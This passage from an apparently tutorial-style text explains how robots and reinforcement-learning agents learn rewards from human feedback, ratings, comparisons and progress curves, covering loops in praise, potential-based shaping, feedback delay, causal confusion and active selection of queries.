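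The same step from the same square thus earned praise or criticism depending on the dog's history. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the agent's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 for an agent that nearly always picks the worst, and about −1 for an agent that nearly always picks the best. The experiment fits this idea only loosely. When a dog repeats its usual route, the advantage is zero, but people in that group gave an average of −18.3. This was the harshest average, although not significantly harsher than −10.8. They may have been comparing the dog with the progress they expected.

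Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + αf ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ are the policy's parameters and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Praise makes the action more likely, and criticism less likely. If f is the advantage, these steps move the policy, on average, towards one that is at least locally optimal. COACH learns no reward model, so the agent stops improving when the trainer leaves.

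MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER on a small wheeled robot with a camera. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view it stayed still, as it should, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the total TAMER had come to predict, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action it follows. But the comparison favoured COACH, since the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors and used teaching strategies it was built to exploit.

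*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep networks that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can end up with a poor policy whether the feedback expresses a reward, the correctness of an action, or an advantage. They prove that an episodic variant converges for all three.

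### Praise that pays for going in circles

Real instructors are less precise than the one in the table. Suppose that one gives the robot +1 for each step towards the dock, including the step into it, and −0.5 for each step away. From the near square, docking earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back and forth forever earns −0.5, +1, −0.5, +1 and so on, which is worth

(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

With a discount factor of 0.5, the loop is worth 0, so the robot docks. Looping and docking are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.82. At 0.99, the loop is worth 24.6, and the instructor would have to reward docking with more than that to get the robot to finish. At 1, the loop's value is infinite, so no bonus for docking is big enough. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

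In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. They rated every possible move on a scale from −1 to +1. For 36 of them, a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden earned the dog a net reward, averaging +1.20. Seventeen people praised roughly the correct moves and punished the others. Another 17 tended to praise any step on the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could collect reward by walking back and forth. Only one person's feedback would have suited a dog that maximises its total reward.

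Of these people, 92% said a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises, so they hadn't simply assumed that dogs are short-sighted. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, and 24 of them still rewarded the loop on the last day. Their praise for correct steps had shrunk by then but not disappeared. In a 2019 follow-up, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues also let people teach live learning algorithms, and again found that people were strongly biased towards using rewards to communicate which actions are correct.

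A reward model trained on such messages has the same loops. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone took 19 reward models that people had trained for a simulated car, which has to rock between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained new agents on each model with different discount factors. All 19 agents with a discount factor of 1 ended with the worst possible score, as did 18 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99. Yet with every model, an agent with a discount factor of 1 earned more predicted approval per attempt than one with a discount factor of 0.

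Those models were learned from people who had been training a greedy agent, which might have influenced their feedback. Knox and Stone therefore asked 42 other people to train an agent in a small maze, with the agent already using the discount factor under test. Of the resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with a net positive reward. Some trainers did adapt their feedback. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

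One remedy is to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. Knox and Stone changed the maze so that an agent that reached the goal returned to the start and kept earning reward. In the charging example, a robot that docks and immediately reappears on the far square earns +1 at every step, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, four times as much as the loop. In the changed maze, agents generally performed well at every discount factor below 1. The problem returned when the agent updated its values mostly for places near its current position, as many practical algorithms do, so the remedy works best when the agent can plan over the whole task. The steering agent doesn't have this problem because lane keeping has no goal that ends the task.

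### Shaping, and the trouble with constants

Another remedy is to give praise for progress in a form that cannot pay for a loop. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out that form in 1999. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each step the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole run, the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

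Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided the state that ends an episode has a potential of zero. This remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change which one is best.

If the robot's near square has a potential of 1, the far square has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.99, a step forward earns 0.99 and a step back earns −1. After discounting, a round trip from the far square earns nothing. From the near square, docking and shuttling both add exactly −1, so the reward for docking itself determines which is better. The mistake of the instructor who gave +1 and −0.5 was to take back only half of the praise when the robot stepped back. Shaping can only speed up learning, however, so some other reward still has to define the task.

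If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, where γ is the discount factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If episodes can end, the ranking can change because longer episodes include the constant more times. For example, an agent that receives −1 per step gets a higher return from a 10-step route than from a 20-step route. Adding 2 to every reward gives it +1 per step, which makes the 20-step route better. A negative constant favors shorter episodes. If a car expects −1 at every step because it can't find its lane, it can get a higher return by crashing when a crash ends the episode.

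Constants are a special problem for learning from comparisons, because comparing equally long clips can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Stone and other colleagues consider the case where people prefer the clip with the better decisions, but the learning algorithm assumes they prefer the clip with more reward. The algorithm then learns something close to the advantage under the best policy, and the agent sums it as if it were a reward.

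In the ideal case the mistake is harmless. When the next state is certain, the advantage can be written as

A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the value of the state. In the table, the agent that sums advantages docks, since 0 beats −1. But now add 0.2 to every number in that column. Docking is worth 0.2, shuttling is worth 1, and the robot never docks.

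The same formula shows when it is safe to sum the judgements of a trainer who compares the agent with its current behaviour. If the trainer watches a single fixed policy, V is that policy's value, and the shaping term doesn't change which policy is optimal. If the policy improves during labelling, V keeps changing. The reward model then averages early praise and late criticism of the same action, and that average may not correspond to shaping by any single potential.

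### When the label arrives

People take time to react, usually 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. At ten frames a second, a half-second delay puts the wrong label on five frames every time a car crosses a lane boundary. The first frames after the car drifts out of the lane are still labelled good, and the first frames after it returns are still labelled bad. If a model's input includes which way the car is moving, it may learn to reward drifting out and penalize coming back. More labels won't remove this error, because it depends on the state.

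COACH corrects for the delay by applying feedback to what the robot did six steps earlier, or about 0.2 seconds. It also keeps a running record of recent actions, known as an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

and changes the policy by αfe. The decay rate λ sets how far back the feedback reaches. The robot decided what to do every 33 milliseconds, so with λ = 0.95, the setting for ordinary feedback, an action's share of the credit halves about every 0.45 seconds. For a special reward of +4, λ was 0.9999 and the share took nearly four minutes to halve. The trainer could use that reward to approve of the entire sequence that had led the robot to its goal.

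TAMER and Deep TAMER assume a probability distribution for the delay between an action and the trainer's feedback, and weight each recent step by the chance that the feedback refers to it. Warnell and colleagues compared a curve that peaks at 0.28 seconds with an even spread from 0.28 to 4 seconds, and the even spread produced agents that bowled better. Trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback usually came two to four seconds after the action that mattered. The peaked curve gives actions that old less than 1% of the credit, compared with 54% for the even spread. The right correction for delay therefore depends on what the trainer is judging as well as on reaction time.

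### Ratings, curves and comparisons

Unlike a binary label, a graded rating can express that drifting over the line is bad and hitting the barrier is terrible. But it doesn't show how far apart the grades are. If a designer codes "bad", "okay" and "good" as 0, 1 and 2 and fits a model to them by squared error, the model learns that "good" is exactly as far above "okay" as "okay" is above "bad", even though the instructor never said the gaps were equal.

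*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the grades. Its method, R4, picks one rollout from each grade, adds up the model's predicted rewards for each rollout and ranks the totals. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the grades. If the grades are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in whole-number jumps, which give no useful gradient for training, so R4 uses a smoothed version. An instructor who rates 30 rollouts, split evenly over three grades, provides 300 pairs whose order is known.

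An earlier method from 2024 sets numerical boundaries between grades and pulls the return of every rollout towards the middle of its grade's range, so a flawless success and a barely acceptable one in the same grade should end up with the same return. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this method can rule out the rater's true reward, whereas R4's loss never does if the ratings contain no errors. Real ratings do contain errors, and in their study with human raters, R4 did better than the older method, but results varied substantially from person to person. They also expect raters to change their standards as the agent improves, so R4 starts with fine distinctions among poor rollouts and later merges them into one low grade.

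In reward sketching, which Cabi and colleagues introduced in 2020, a person watches a recording and draws a curve of how close the robot is to its goal. The curve gives a number for every moment and shows where progress stopped. However, its height behaves like a potential. If an agent receives the height itself as its reward, with a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever at 0.9 is worth 90, while finishing at 1 is worth 1. Rewarding changes in height, in the shaping form above, removes the incentive to hover, but the task then needs a separate reward for success.

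Comparisons avoid numbers altogether. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used to turn summed rewards into a probability of preference is the Bradley-Terry model. Its general form has an extra parameter β for how consistently the person chooses:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂))

Christiano and colleagues' version has β = 1. Raising β to 3 has the same effect as tripling clip 1's lead, and at β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either clip. Training uses the same logarithmic loss as the steering agent's imitation policy. At β = 1 and a lead of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. Comparisons alone can't separate β from the size of the rewards, since doubling all rewards and halving β gives the same probabilities.

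A comparison usually conveys less information than a rating. It requires the instructor to watch two clips and gives them no way to indicate that both are terrible. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people reported less mental effort with ratings, so comparisons aren't always the easier format.

Each format leaves out something different, so it is natural to mix them. Metz and colleagues may have found no overall winner partly because the best kind of feedback depends on how much of it there is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each kind narrows down the possible rewards in a small simulated task. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them most, because each demonstrated action rules out every reward that favours another action in the same state, whereas a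 comparison rules out only the rewards that favour the rejected clip. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. When all the feedback came from one environment, even an unlimited amount left several rewards possible, so Larian and colleagues choose which environments to teach in before choosing what to ask.

Their analysis treats every kind of feedback as evidence about total reward. If a person prefers a clip because the robot did better than usual, the inference from that choice is wrong, and adding demonstrations or ratings does not correct it.

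## How can a reward be learned from few labels?

People have to watch a robot before they can judge it, so labels are slow to collect. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) needed about a day to collect 200 preference rankings for one robot task.

A reward model that starts from raw images needs many labels, because it has to learn from them which parts of the image matter as well as what the instructor prefers. The steering agent's reward network received 165,888 numbers for each label, while the lane label depends on little more than the car's distance from the edge of the road. Even a weighted sum of the pixels, which is about the simplest reward model possible, would have more than five times as many weights as there were labelled frames. It could almost certainly reproduce random labels exactly, so a perfect fit to the instructor's labels would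 be no evidence that it recognised the lane. Convolutional networks reduce the problem, but they still have to learn their filters.

A representation is a function φ that turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. If φ produces 100 features, the reward model on top of it can be as simple as

R(s) = tanh(w · φ(s) + b)

which has 101 adjustable parameters: 100 weights w and a constant b. A model this small usually can't reproduce coin-toss labels on more than about 200 frames. If it fits several hundred real labels, it has probably found a real pattern. A good representation also puts situations that deserve similar rewards close together, so that one label informs the model about many frames. However, the reward can't depend on anything that φ leaves out.

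### Features chosen by hand

In 2014, Daniel and colleagues trained a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a small cardboard box containing 350 grams of metal. The hand had no camera and no information about where its fingers touched the box. The robot calculated the force at each fingertip from its joint torques, and the reward model received only the sizes of those forces.

Daniel and colleagues also wrote a simple reward by hand that aimed for a certain total of the same forces. With this reward the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it upright, whereas it learned to do both with the reward learned from ratings. The forces therefore contained information about the box's orientation that a model could learn to extract using ratings, although the researchers found it hard to write the rule themselves.

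The forces also don't depend directly on which object the hand is holding, so the reward could transfer to other objects. Daniel and colleagues reused it for a wooden pestle of similar size but different shape. In the one trial they ran, the robot learned a reliable grasp without new ratings.

The designer has to know which features to choose, though. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, point out that their reward model can learn how much each feature matters, so the designer can include some that turn out to be irrelevant. But the model can't make up for a missing feature, and it needs more labels when a feature is in a form that is hard to relate to the reward. In a simulated reaching task, for example, the true reward depended on the distance between the tip of a robot arm and a target. The researchers made the task harder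 by giving the reward model the arm's five joint angles instead of that distance, so it also had to learn the arm's geometry from ratings.

### Features from the imitation policy

A robot that starts from an imitation policy already has a representation, learned from demonstrations without any judgements. The steering agent's policy network learned from about 70,000 recorded key presses. To reuse that network's 100 features for a reward, a programmer copies every layer except the last, adds a new last layer with one output and random weights, and trains the new network on the instructor's labels.

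The copied layers can stay frozen during this training, so that only the 101 parameters of the new layer change. Alternatively, training can fine-tune every layer, starting from the copied values. As in the Q-network, a random last layer could then spoil the copied features, and one remedy is again to train the new layer alone at first. Hilleli and El-Yaniv initialised their reward network from the policy too, but they describe this remedy only for the Q-network.

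This method is weak because a policy learns features for predicting actions, and a judgement may depend on something else. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's demonstrator ignored the lane markings, while the later reward depended entirely on the lane. Suppose the car is driving straight ahead in the second lane in one frame and in the third lane in another. The demonstrator would press no key in either case, so nothing in the policy's training requires the two frames to have different features. If their features are identical, R(s) is identical too, whatever the values of w and b. With equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, the frozen model minimises its squared error by outputting 0 for both frames, and that error stays at 1 however many labels the instructor adds.

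Predicting actions doesn't require the features to hold much information, either. The probabilities of the three keys add up to 1, so two numbers per image determine all three. Training adjusts the network only to improve those two numbers, so any other information in its 100 features is a by-product.

Some by-products are useful. A policy that copies a racing driver needs some measure of the distance to the edge of the road, because the driver steers away from the edge, and that distance also indicates the lane. But the measure only has to be precise near the edge, where the driver reacts to it, so the policy could treat a wide range of positions in the middle of the road as the same.

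Fine-tuning can recover a feature that the policy discarded, because the network still receives the whole image. But the network then has to learn that feature from the instructor's labels, which copying was meant to avoid. The steering agent's reward network reached 97% accuracy, so it had usable features by the end of training, but they could have come from the policy or from the labels. Its accuracy fell to 66% with a fifth of the labels, as we would expect if it had to relearn the features from them, though there are other possible explanations. Hilleli and El-Yaniv could have tested where the features came from by freezing the copied layers and measuring the network's accuracy after training only the last layer.

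### Reading failure from a robot's policy

*SAFE* (2025) describes a test of this kind on much larger policies. These are vision-language-action models, which start as vision-language models and then learn from robot demonstrations to output movements. The researchers left each policy unchanged, took the features from its last layer, and trained a small network to predict from them whether the robot would fail. In one version, the failure score at step t is

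s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

where e stands for the policy's features at each step, g is a network with two layers, and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed rollout and down at every step of a successful one. A person only has to label each rollout as a success or a failure, and doesn't have to find the moment when things went wrong.

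The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts of each task and kept three tasks out of training. On the ten training tasks, a failed rollout scored higher than a successful one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the three new tasks, this happened 64% of the time.

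The policy's features contain information about failure on familiar tasks. Comparing a rollout's features with stored features from earlier successes and failures, without a trained detector, scored 80% on the training tasks. The comparison scored 60% on new tasks, so neither it nor the trained detector transferred well. In simulation, where the tasks were less varied, the trained detector averaged 78% on new tasks.

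This is only weak evidence that action prediction preserves the information a judge needs, because the policies began as vision-language models and may have kept features from that earlier training. The steering agent's policy, by contrast, learned from key presses alone.

A good failure detector can be a poor reward. In one simulated benchmark, *SAFE* flagged 40% of failures after the first timestep, when the robot had hardly moved, so it must have been responding mostly to the starting situation. This is useful for an alarm, but a score that is largely settled at the start doesn't show the robot which later actions were good.

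The detector also depends on one policy's features. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, notes that researchers must refit such detectors for every policy. The *SAFE* experiments required separate detectors even for two versions of the same model trained on different robots. If a detector served as a reward, reinforcement learning would change the policy and therefore the features the detector depends on, so the designer would need to keep a frozen copy of the original policy to compute the reward.

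### Features from large image and video collections

General-purpose visual features avoid this dependence on a policy. They come from networks trained on large collections of images or video, and some give a reward with no labels for the new task at all. VIP, a method from 2023, learns features in which distance to a picture of the goal acts as a value, meaning an estimate of how far the robot still has to go. The simplest reward of this type is

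R(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(goal)‖

so the reward rises as the current image becomes more similar to the goal image. LIV, from the same year, also aligns images with language, so that a written instruction can take the place of the picture.

A reward based on similarity to the goal can fall even while the robot is making progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a robot that backs away from an object to get a better grip, which may move its features further from the goal.

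Researchers can instead keep general features frozen and train a reward on top of them. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) does this with DINOv3, an image network with 21 million parameters. DINOv3 divides each camera image into 1,024 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The method keeps these local descriptions, not just a summary of the whole image, because rewards for handling objects often depend on exactly where things are. A trainable network combines the patch descriptions from two cameras with a written instruction and outputs a score.

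They trained it on pairs of states with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is used for human comparisons, but the correct order of each pair came from reward formulas in a simulator, not from a person.

With 24 simulated tasks in the training data, the model ordered 93% of pairs correctly. On the unseen task of closing a drawer, which the training data only showed being opened, it ordered 51% correctly, about the same as guessing. This was partly a result of the test, in which the true reward for closing the drawer was nearly all-or-nothing, while the model predicted gradual changes. When Krack and colleagues looked only at rollouts from a competent policy, the correlation between predicted and true order fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 means an identical order.

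They also trained policies on eight of the familiar tasks, combining the simulator's success signal with shaping that used the model's score as the potential. This solved several tasks that the success signal alone did not, but no reward they tried was enough for the hardest one, an assembly task.

*Rewarding DINO* shows that frozen general features contain enough detail for a precise reward on familiar tasks, but not that a few labels are enough to learn that reward. The network on top of the frozen features has over two million weights, and its training data contained 169,018 labelled steps, which gave more than 900 million pairs. A person could not supply that many labels.

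### Features that follow a person's preferences

General-purpose features represent everything in view, including much that an instructor doesn't care about. Tian and colleagues describe a robot that had learned to pick up a bag of chips from many people's demonstrations. Its user wanted it to hold the bag by the edges, but it often squeezed the middle, which could crush the chips. The two grips differ in only a small part of the picture, so their general-purpose features may be similar.

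RAPL, a method that *What Matters to You?* (2023) introduced, uses human rankings only to fine-tune a pretrained image network. A person ranks three videos of the robot, and training assumes that the second-best is more similar to the best than the worst is. If d₁₂ is the distance in features between the best and second-best videos, and d₁₃ is the distance between the best and the worst, the model gives this ordering a probability of

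e^(−d₁₂) / (e^(−d₁₂) + e^(−d₁₃))

With distances of 1 and 3, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the features to make people's rankings more probable, so differences that affect the rankings grow and others shrink.

Computing the reward needs no further labels. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of items, matches the frames of the robot's video to those of a preferred video so that the total distance between their features is as small as possible. A frame from the robot's video gets a high reward if it closely matches the preferred video.

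From 20 human rankings, Tian and colleagues built a reward that could rank new rollouts automatically. They used those automatic rankings to fine-tune robot policies for picking up a chip bag, picking up a cup and putting a fork in a bowl. This took a fifth of the human rankings they would otherwise have needed.

The saving in labels depends on the assumption that videos of similar quality have similar features. But two videos can be equally good for different reasons, and a bad video can differ from the best one by a single careless moment. RAPL therefore has to adjust the features until the distance between videos reflects human preferences, and 20 rankings may not cover every detail that matters. The artificial rankings repeat any mistake in the learned features, and generating more rankings does not correct it.

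### Cues that accompany success

Labels show which behaviour the instructor approved of, but not why. If a feature unrelated to the instructor's reason was always present when the behaviour was good, the reward model may rely on that feature instead. Researchers call this causal confusion.

Suppose an instructor labels driving in the correct lane at noon and in the wrong lanes at dusk. One feature, x, is 1 in the correct lane and −1 elsewhere. Another, c, measures brightness and is 2 at noon and −2 at dusk. A linear reward model

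R = w₁x + w₂c

fits every label perfectly if w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and the labels can't decide among them. Ordinary gradient training, starting from zero, increases each weight in proportion to its feature and ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. Brightness then supplies 80% of the reward, simply because its numbers are larger. If the car drives in the wrong lane at noon, the model gives it −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, a clearly positive reward.

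Brightness perfectly predicts the labels from these two drives, so neither more labels nor a validation set from the same drives would help. A good representation helps only if it makes the lane easier to detect than the brightness.

Elapsed time is a common misleading cue in robot data. In one of the simulated benchmarks in *SAFE*, a rollout ended as soon as the robot succeeded, while failed rollouts ran until the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would have separated successes from failures perfectly. *SAFE* therefore compared all rollouts of a task at the same step, early enough that even the shortest was still running.

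Designers can also hide a suspicious input from the network, as Hilleli and El-Yaniv did with the speedometer. Liang, Lin and colleagues describe two ways to hide time from a model that estimates progress. ReWiND, a reward model from 2025, marks the position of only the first frame in a video, and GVL shuffles the frames before a vision-language model estimates how complete the task is in each.

Masking works only if the designer thinks of the right cue and can remove all of it. The steering networks could still have estimated the car's speed from the movement between their two images. Masking can also hide something the judgement needs, such as speed when the instructor is judging safety.

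Varying a cue is an alternative to hiding it. Krack and colleagues randomised the position of the camera on the robot's gripper during training, so the model couldn't rely on an object appearing at particular pixels. In the driving example, the instructor could label a few frames of the wrong lane at noon, which would be more useful than thousands more frames in which lane and light vary together.

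### Choosing what to label

Daniel and colleagues let the robot choose which rollouts a person should rate. Their reward model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the rating of a new rollout from its similarity to rated ones and also estimates how uncertain that prediction is. If o and o′ are the features of two rollouts, their similarity is

k(o, o′) = θ₀² e^(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²)

where θ₀ sets how much ratings vary overall, and θ₁ sets how far apart two rollouts can be and still count as similar. For a new rollout, the predicted rating μ and its variance σ² are

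μ = kᵀK⁻¹R

σ² = k(o, o) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here R lists the ratings so far, k lists the new rollout's similarities to the rated ones, and K is the table of similarities among the rated rollouts, with β added along its diagonal. β is the variance in the ratings due to the rater's inconsistency, and the model estimates it from the data.

A small example with one feature shows how these formulas choose a question. Suppose the feature is grip force in newtons, θ₀ and θ₁ are both 1, and β is 0.04. Ratings run from −1 to 1. A person has rated one grasp, with a force of 2 newtons, as −1 because the box fell. With a single rating, the formulas reduce to

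μ = kR / (1 + β)

σ² = 1 − k² / (1 + β)

The robot has also tried grasps at 2.2 and 4 newtons. The grasp at 2.2 newtons has a similarity of 0.98 to the rated one, so its predicted rating is −0.98/1.04 = −0.94 and its σ is 0.28. The grasp at 4 newtons has a similarity of only 0.14, so its predicted rating stays near zero, at −0.13, and its σ is 0.99.

The robot first picks the grasp that is most likely to beat the best rating so far. If predictions follow a bell curve, this chance is Φ((μ − best)/σ), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The robot then asks for a rating only if σ/√β exceeds a threshold λ, so that its uncertainty is clearly larger than the rater's noise. With λ = 3, the setting from the grasping experiment, it asks for a rating of the grasp at 4 newtons. If the rating is 0.8, the robot tries 4.2 and 6 newtons in the next round and gets the results in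 the last two rows.

| Grasp | Predicted rating μ | Uncertainty σ | Chance of beating the best | σ/√β | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 2.2 N | −0.94 | 0.28 | 58% | 1.4 | Not picked |
| Round 1: 4 N | −0.13 | 0.99 | 81% | 5.0 | Picked, asks |
| Round 2: 4.2 N | 0.80 | 0.27 | 49% | 1.4 | Picked, doesn't ask |
| Round 2: 6 N | 0.12 | 0.99 | 25% | 5.0 | Not picked |

In round 2 the robot learns from the predicted ratings without asking the instructor for any. This selection method favours grasps that already look good, so the robot doesn't find out whether 6 newtons would be better still. Daniel and colleagues compared four selection methods in simulation and found that this one needed the fewest ratings but led to the lowest final reward, by a small margin.

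### Six ratings for 150 grasps

In the real experiment, the robot made 150 grasps in each of three trials. It asked for six ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, and learned to grasp the box in all three. In the third trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps. The old grasp stopped working, and the robot's new attempts produced forces unlike any that the expert had rated. Uncertainty rose, so the robot asked for more ratings, which would not have been possible with a fixed set of labels, and it learned a different grasp.

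These counts come from favourable conditions. The model had only a few fingertip forces to learn from, each rating covered a whole grasp, and the researchers themselves were the expert raters. *SAFE* used 60 labelled rollouts per task on its real robot, but had to learn from a large network's features across ten tasks. It also selected equal numbers of successes and failures instead of the most informative rollouts.

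Learning from ratings also worked about as well as learning from demonstrations. In a simulated task where a movement had to pass through one given point, five ratings led to an average score of 995, while inverse reinforcement learning from five slightly imperfect demonstrations reached 983. When the movement had to pass through two points, five demonstrations reached 994 and five ratings 971, but with ten of each, ratings reached 998 and demonstrations 996.

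The query rule has two weaknesses. A more erratic rater raises β, which lowers σ/√β, so the robot asks that rater fewer questions even though it needs more answers to average out the noise. The model also measures uncertainty only in terms of its features. If two grasps produce the same forces but one tilts the box, the model treats them as the same grasp, and once the robot has a few ratings for the grasp that keeps the box upright, it won't ask about the one that tilts it.

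The rule can also request ratings for behaviour that no longer matters, because a reward model can be very uncertain about grasps that the policy has stopped making. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues therefore estimate how much a rating would change the policy. For each candidate rollout, their algorithm assumes a plausible rating, updates the reward model and the policy, and compares the new policy with the one it would get without that rating. It requests a rating only if the expected difference is large enough. In the simulated reaching task, this achieved about the same reward with fewer ratings than the earlier rule, which had kept requesting them after the policy stopped improving.

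The same idea works for comparisons. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, doubt that people can give reliable numerical ratings, so their robot shows two rollouts and asks which is better. It picks the pair with the largest value of

H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the model's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew the person's true reward, which is high when the person finds the choice difficult. If two rollouts are equally good, the person's answer is a coin toss, both terms are 1 bit, and the question is worth nothing. If half of the plausible rewards strongly favour one rollout and half strongly favour the other, the person will find the choice easy, and the answer is worth nearly a full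 bit.

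## How do learned rewards train physical robots?

A physical robot practises in real time, and its attempts need judging. Daniel and colleagues' robot hand needed just a few ratings because its reward model's only input was fingertip forces. In 2019, two teams trained robot arms from camera images, which give a reward model much more to learn. One team let the robot practise and occasionally prompt a person for feedback, and the other trained policies on stored recordings.

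### Photographs of success and a few questions

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues taught a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. For each task, a person supplied 80 photographs of the finished result and no demonstrations. A network learned to estimate the probability p that a camera image showed success, and the robot's reward for each image was log p. An image with p = 0.01 gets a reward of −4.6, one with p = 0.5 gets −0.7, and one with p = 0.9 gets −0.1, so the reward can rise before the task is complete. To make the rise smoother, Singh and colleagues also trained the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

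The robot failed all three tasks when the classifier was trained only once, before practice. During practice, a robot can reach scenes unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier wrongly accepts some of them as successes.

Singh and colleagues combined two remedies. First, they labelled the images that the robot saw during practice as failures, so a false success lost its reward if the robot kept returning to it. Real successes were also labelled as failures, but they resembled the photographs, which raised their scores again. Second, at fixed intervals, the robot showed a person the image with the highest p since the last question. If the person confirmed that it was a success, the image was added to the photographs. Daniel and colleagues' robot asked about grasps only when it was uncertain of the rating, but Singh and colleagues found that asking about the most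 uncertain images worked poorly, because a robot exploits the images that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

With both remedies, the robot succeeded in all ten trials of each task. Without the questions, it succeeded in none of the mug trials, all of the cloth trials and 60% of the book trials. With the questions alone, it succeeded in 60% of the mug trials, all of the cloth trials and none of the book trials. Results with only one remedy varied a lot between training runs in simulation, so the exact percentages are not very informative, but only the combination worked on every task.

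The person answered 25 questions about the mug, 50 about the cloth and 75 about the book, during practice that lasted from 90 minutes to about four hours. The questions covered fewer than one in 200 of the images the robot saw. The method suits tasks in which a single picture shows whether the robot has succeeded. It can reward the robot for placing a book in any free gap, but it can't penalise the robot for slamming the book in.

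### Reusing old recordings for new tasks

For *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) stored over 400 hours of recordings of everything their robots did, including demonstrations, random movements and failed attempts. To teach the robots a new task, a person demonstrated it by remote control, and annotators drew progress curves for some of the recordings. A reward model trained on those curves then scored every stored step for the new task, so the robots could also learn from recordings of other tasks. For example, an attempt to stack a green block on a red one also contains useful data about lifting the green block.

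Annotators agreed on which moments in a recording were better, but they drew their curves on different scales. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the model mainly to get the order right. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another frame of the same recording, the loss is

max(0, r(worse frame) − r(better frame) + 0.1)

where r is the predicted reward. If the model predicts 0.50 for the worse frame and 0.55 for the better one, the loss is 0.05, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1. Another part of the loss pushes predictions above 0.9 for frames that the annotator marked as successful and below 0.7 for the rest.

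Batch reinforcement learning then trained a policy on the stored steps without moving the robot. A policy network learned to choose actions to which a Q-network assigned high values. Each attempt lasted 20 seconds unless the robot had to stop for safety, so a robot that finished early kept earning a high reward, which removed the incentive to hover just short of the goal.

The robot ran the new policy, and the team added the recordings to the store. Early policies often learned behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Annotators drew new curves for some of those recordings, and the team retrained the reward model and then the policy. This usually took two or three rounds per task. The finished policies could stack blocks, lift a cloth and plug in a USB key, and in some cases outperformed the people who operated the robot remotely.

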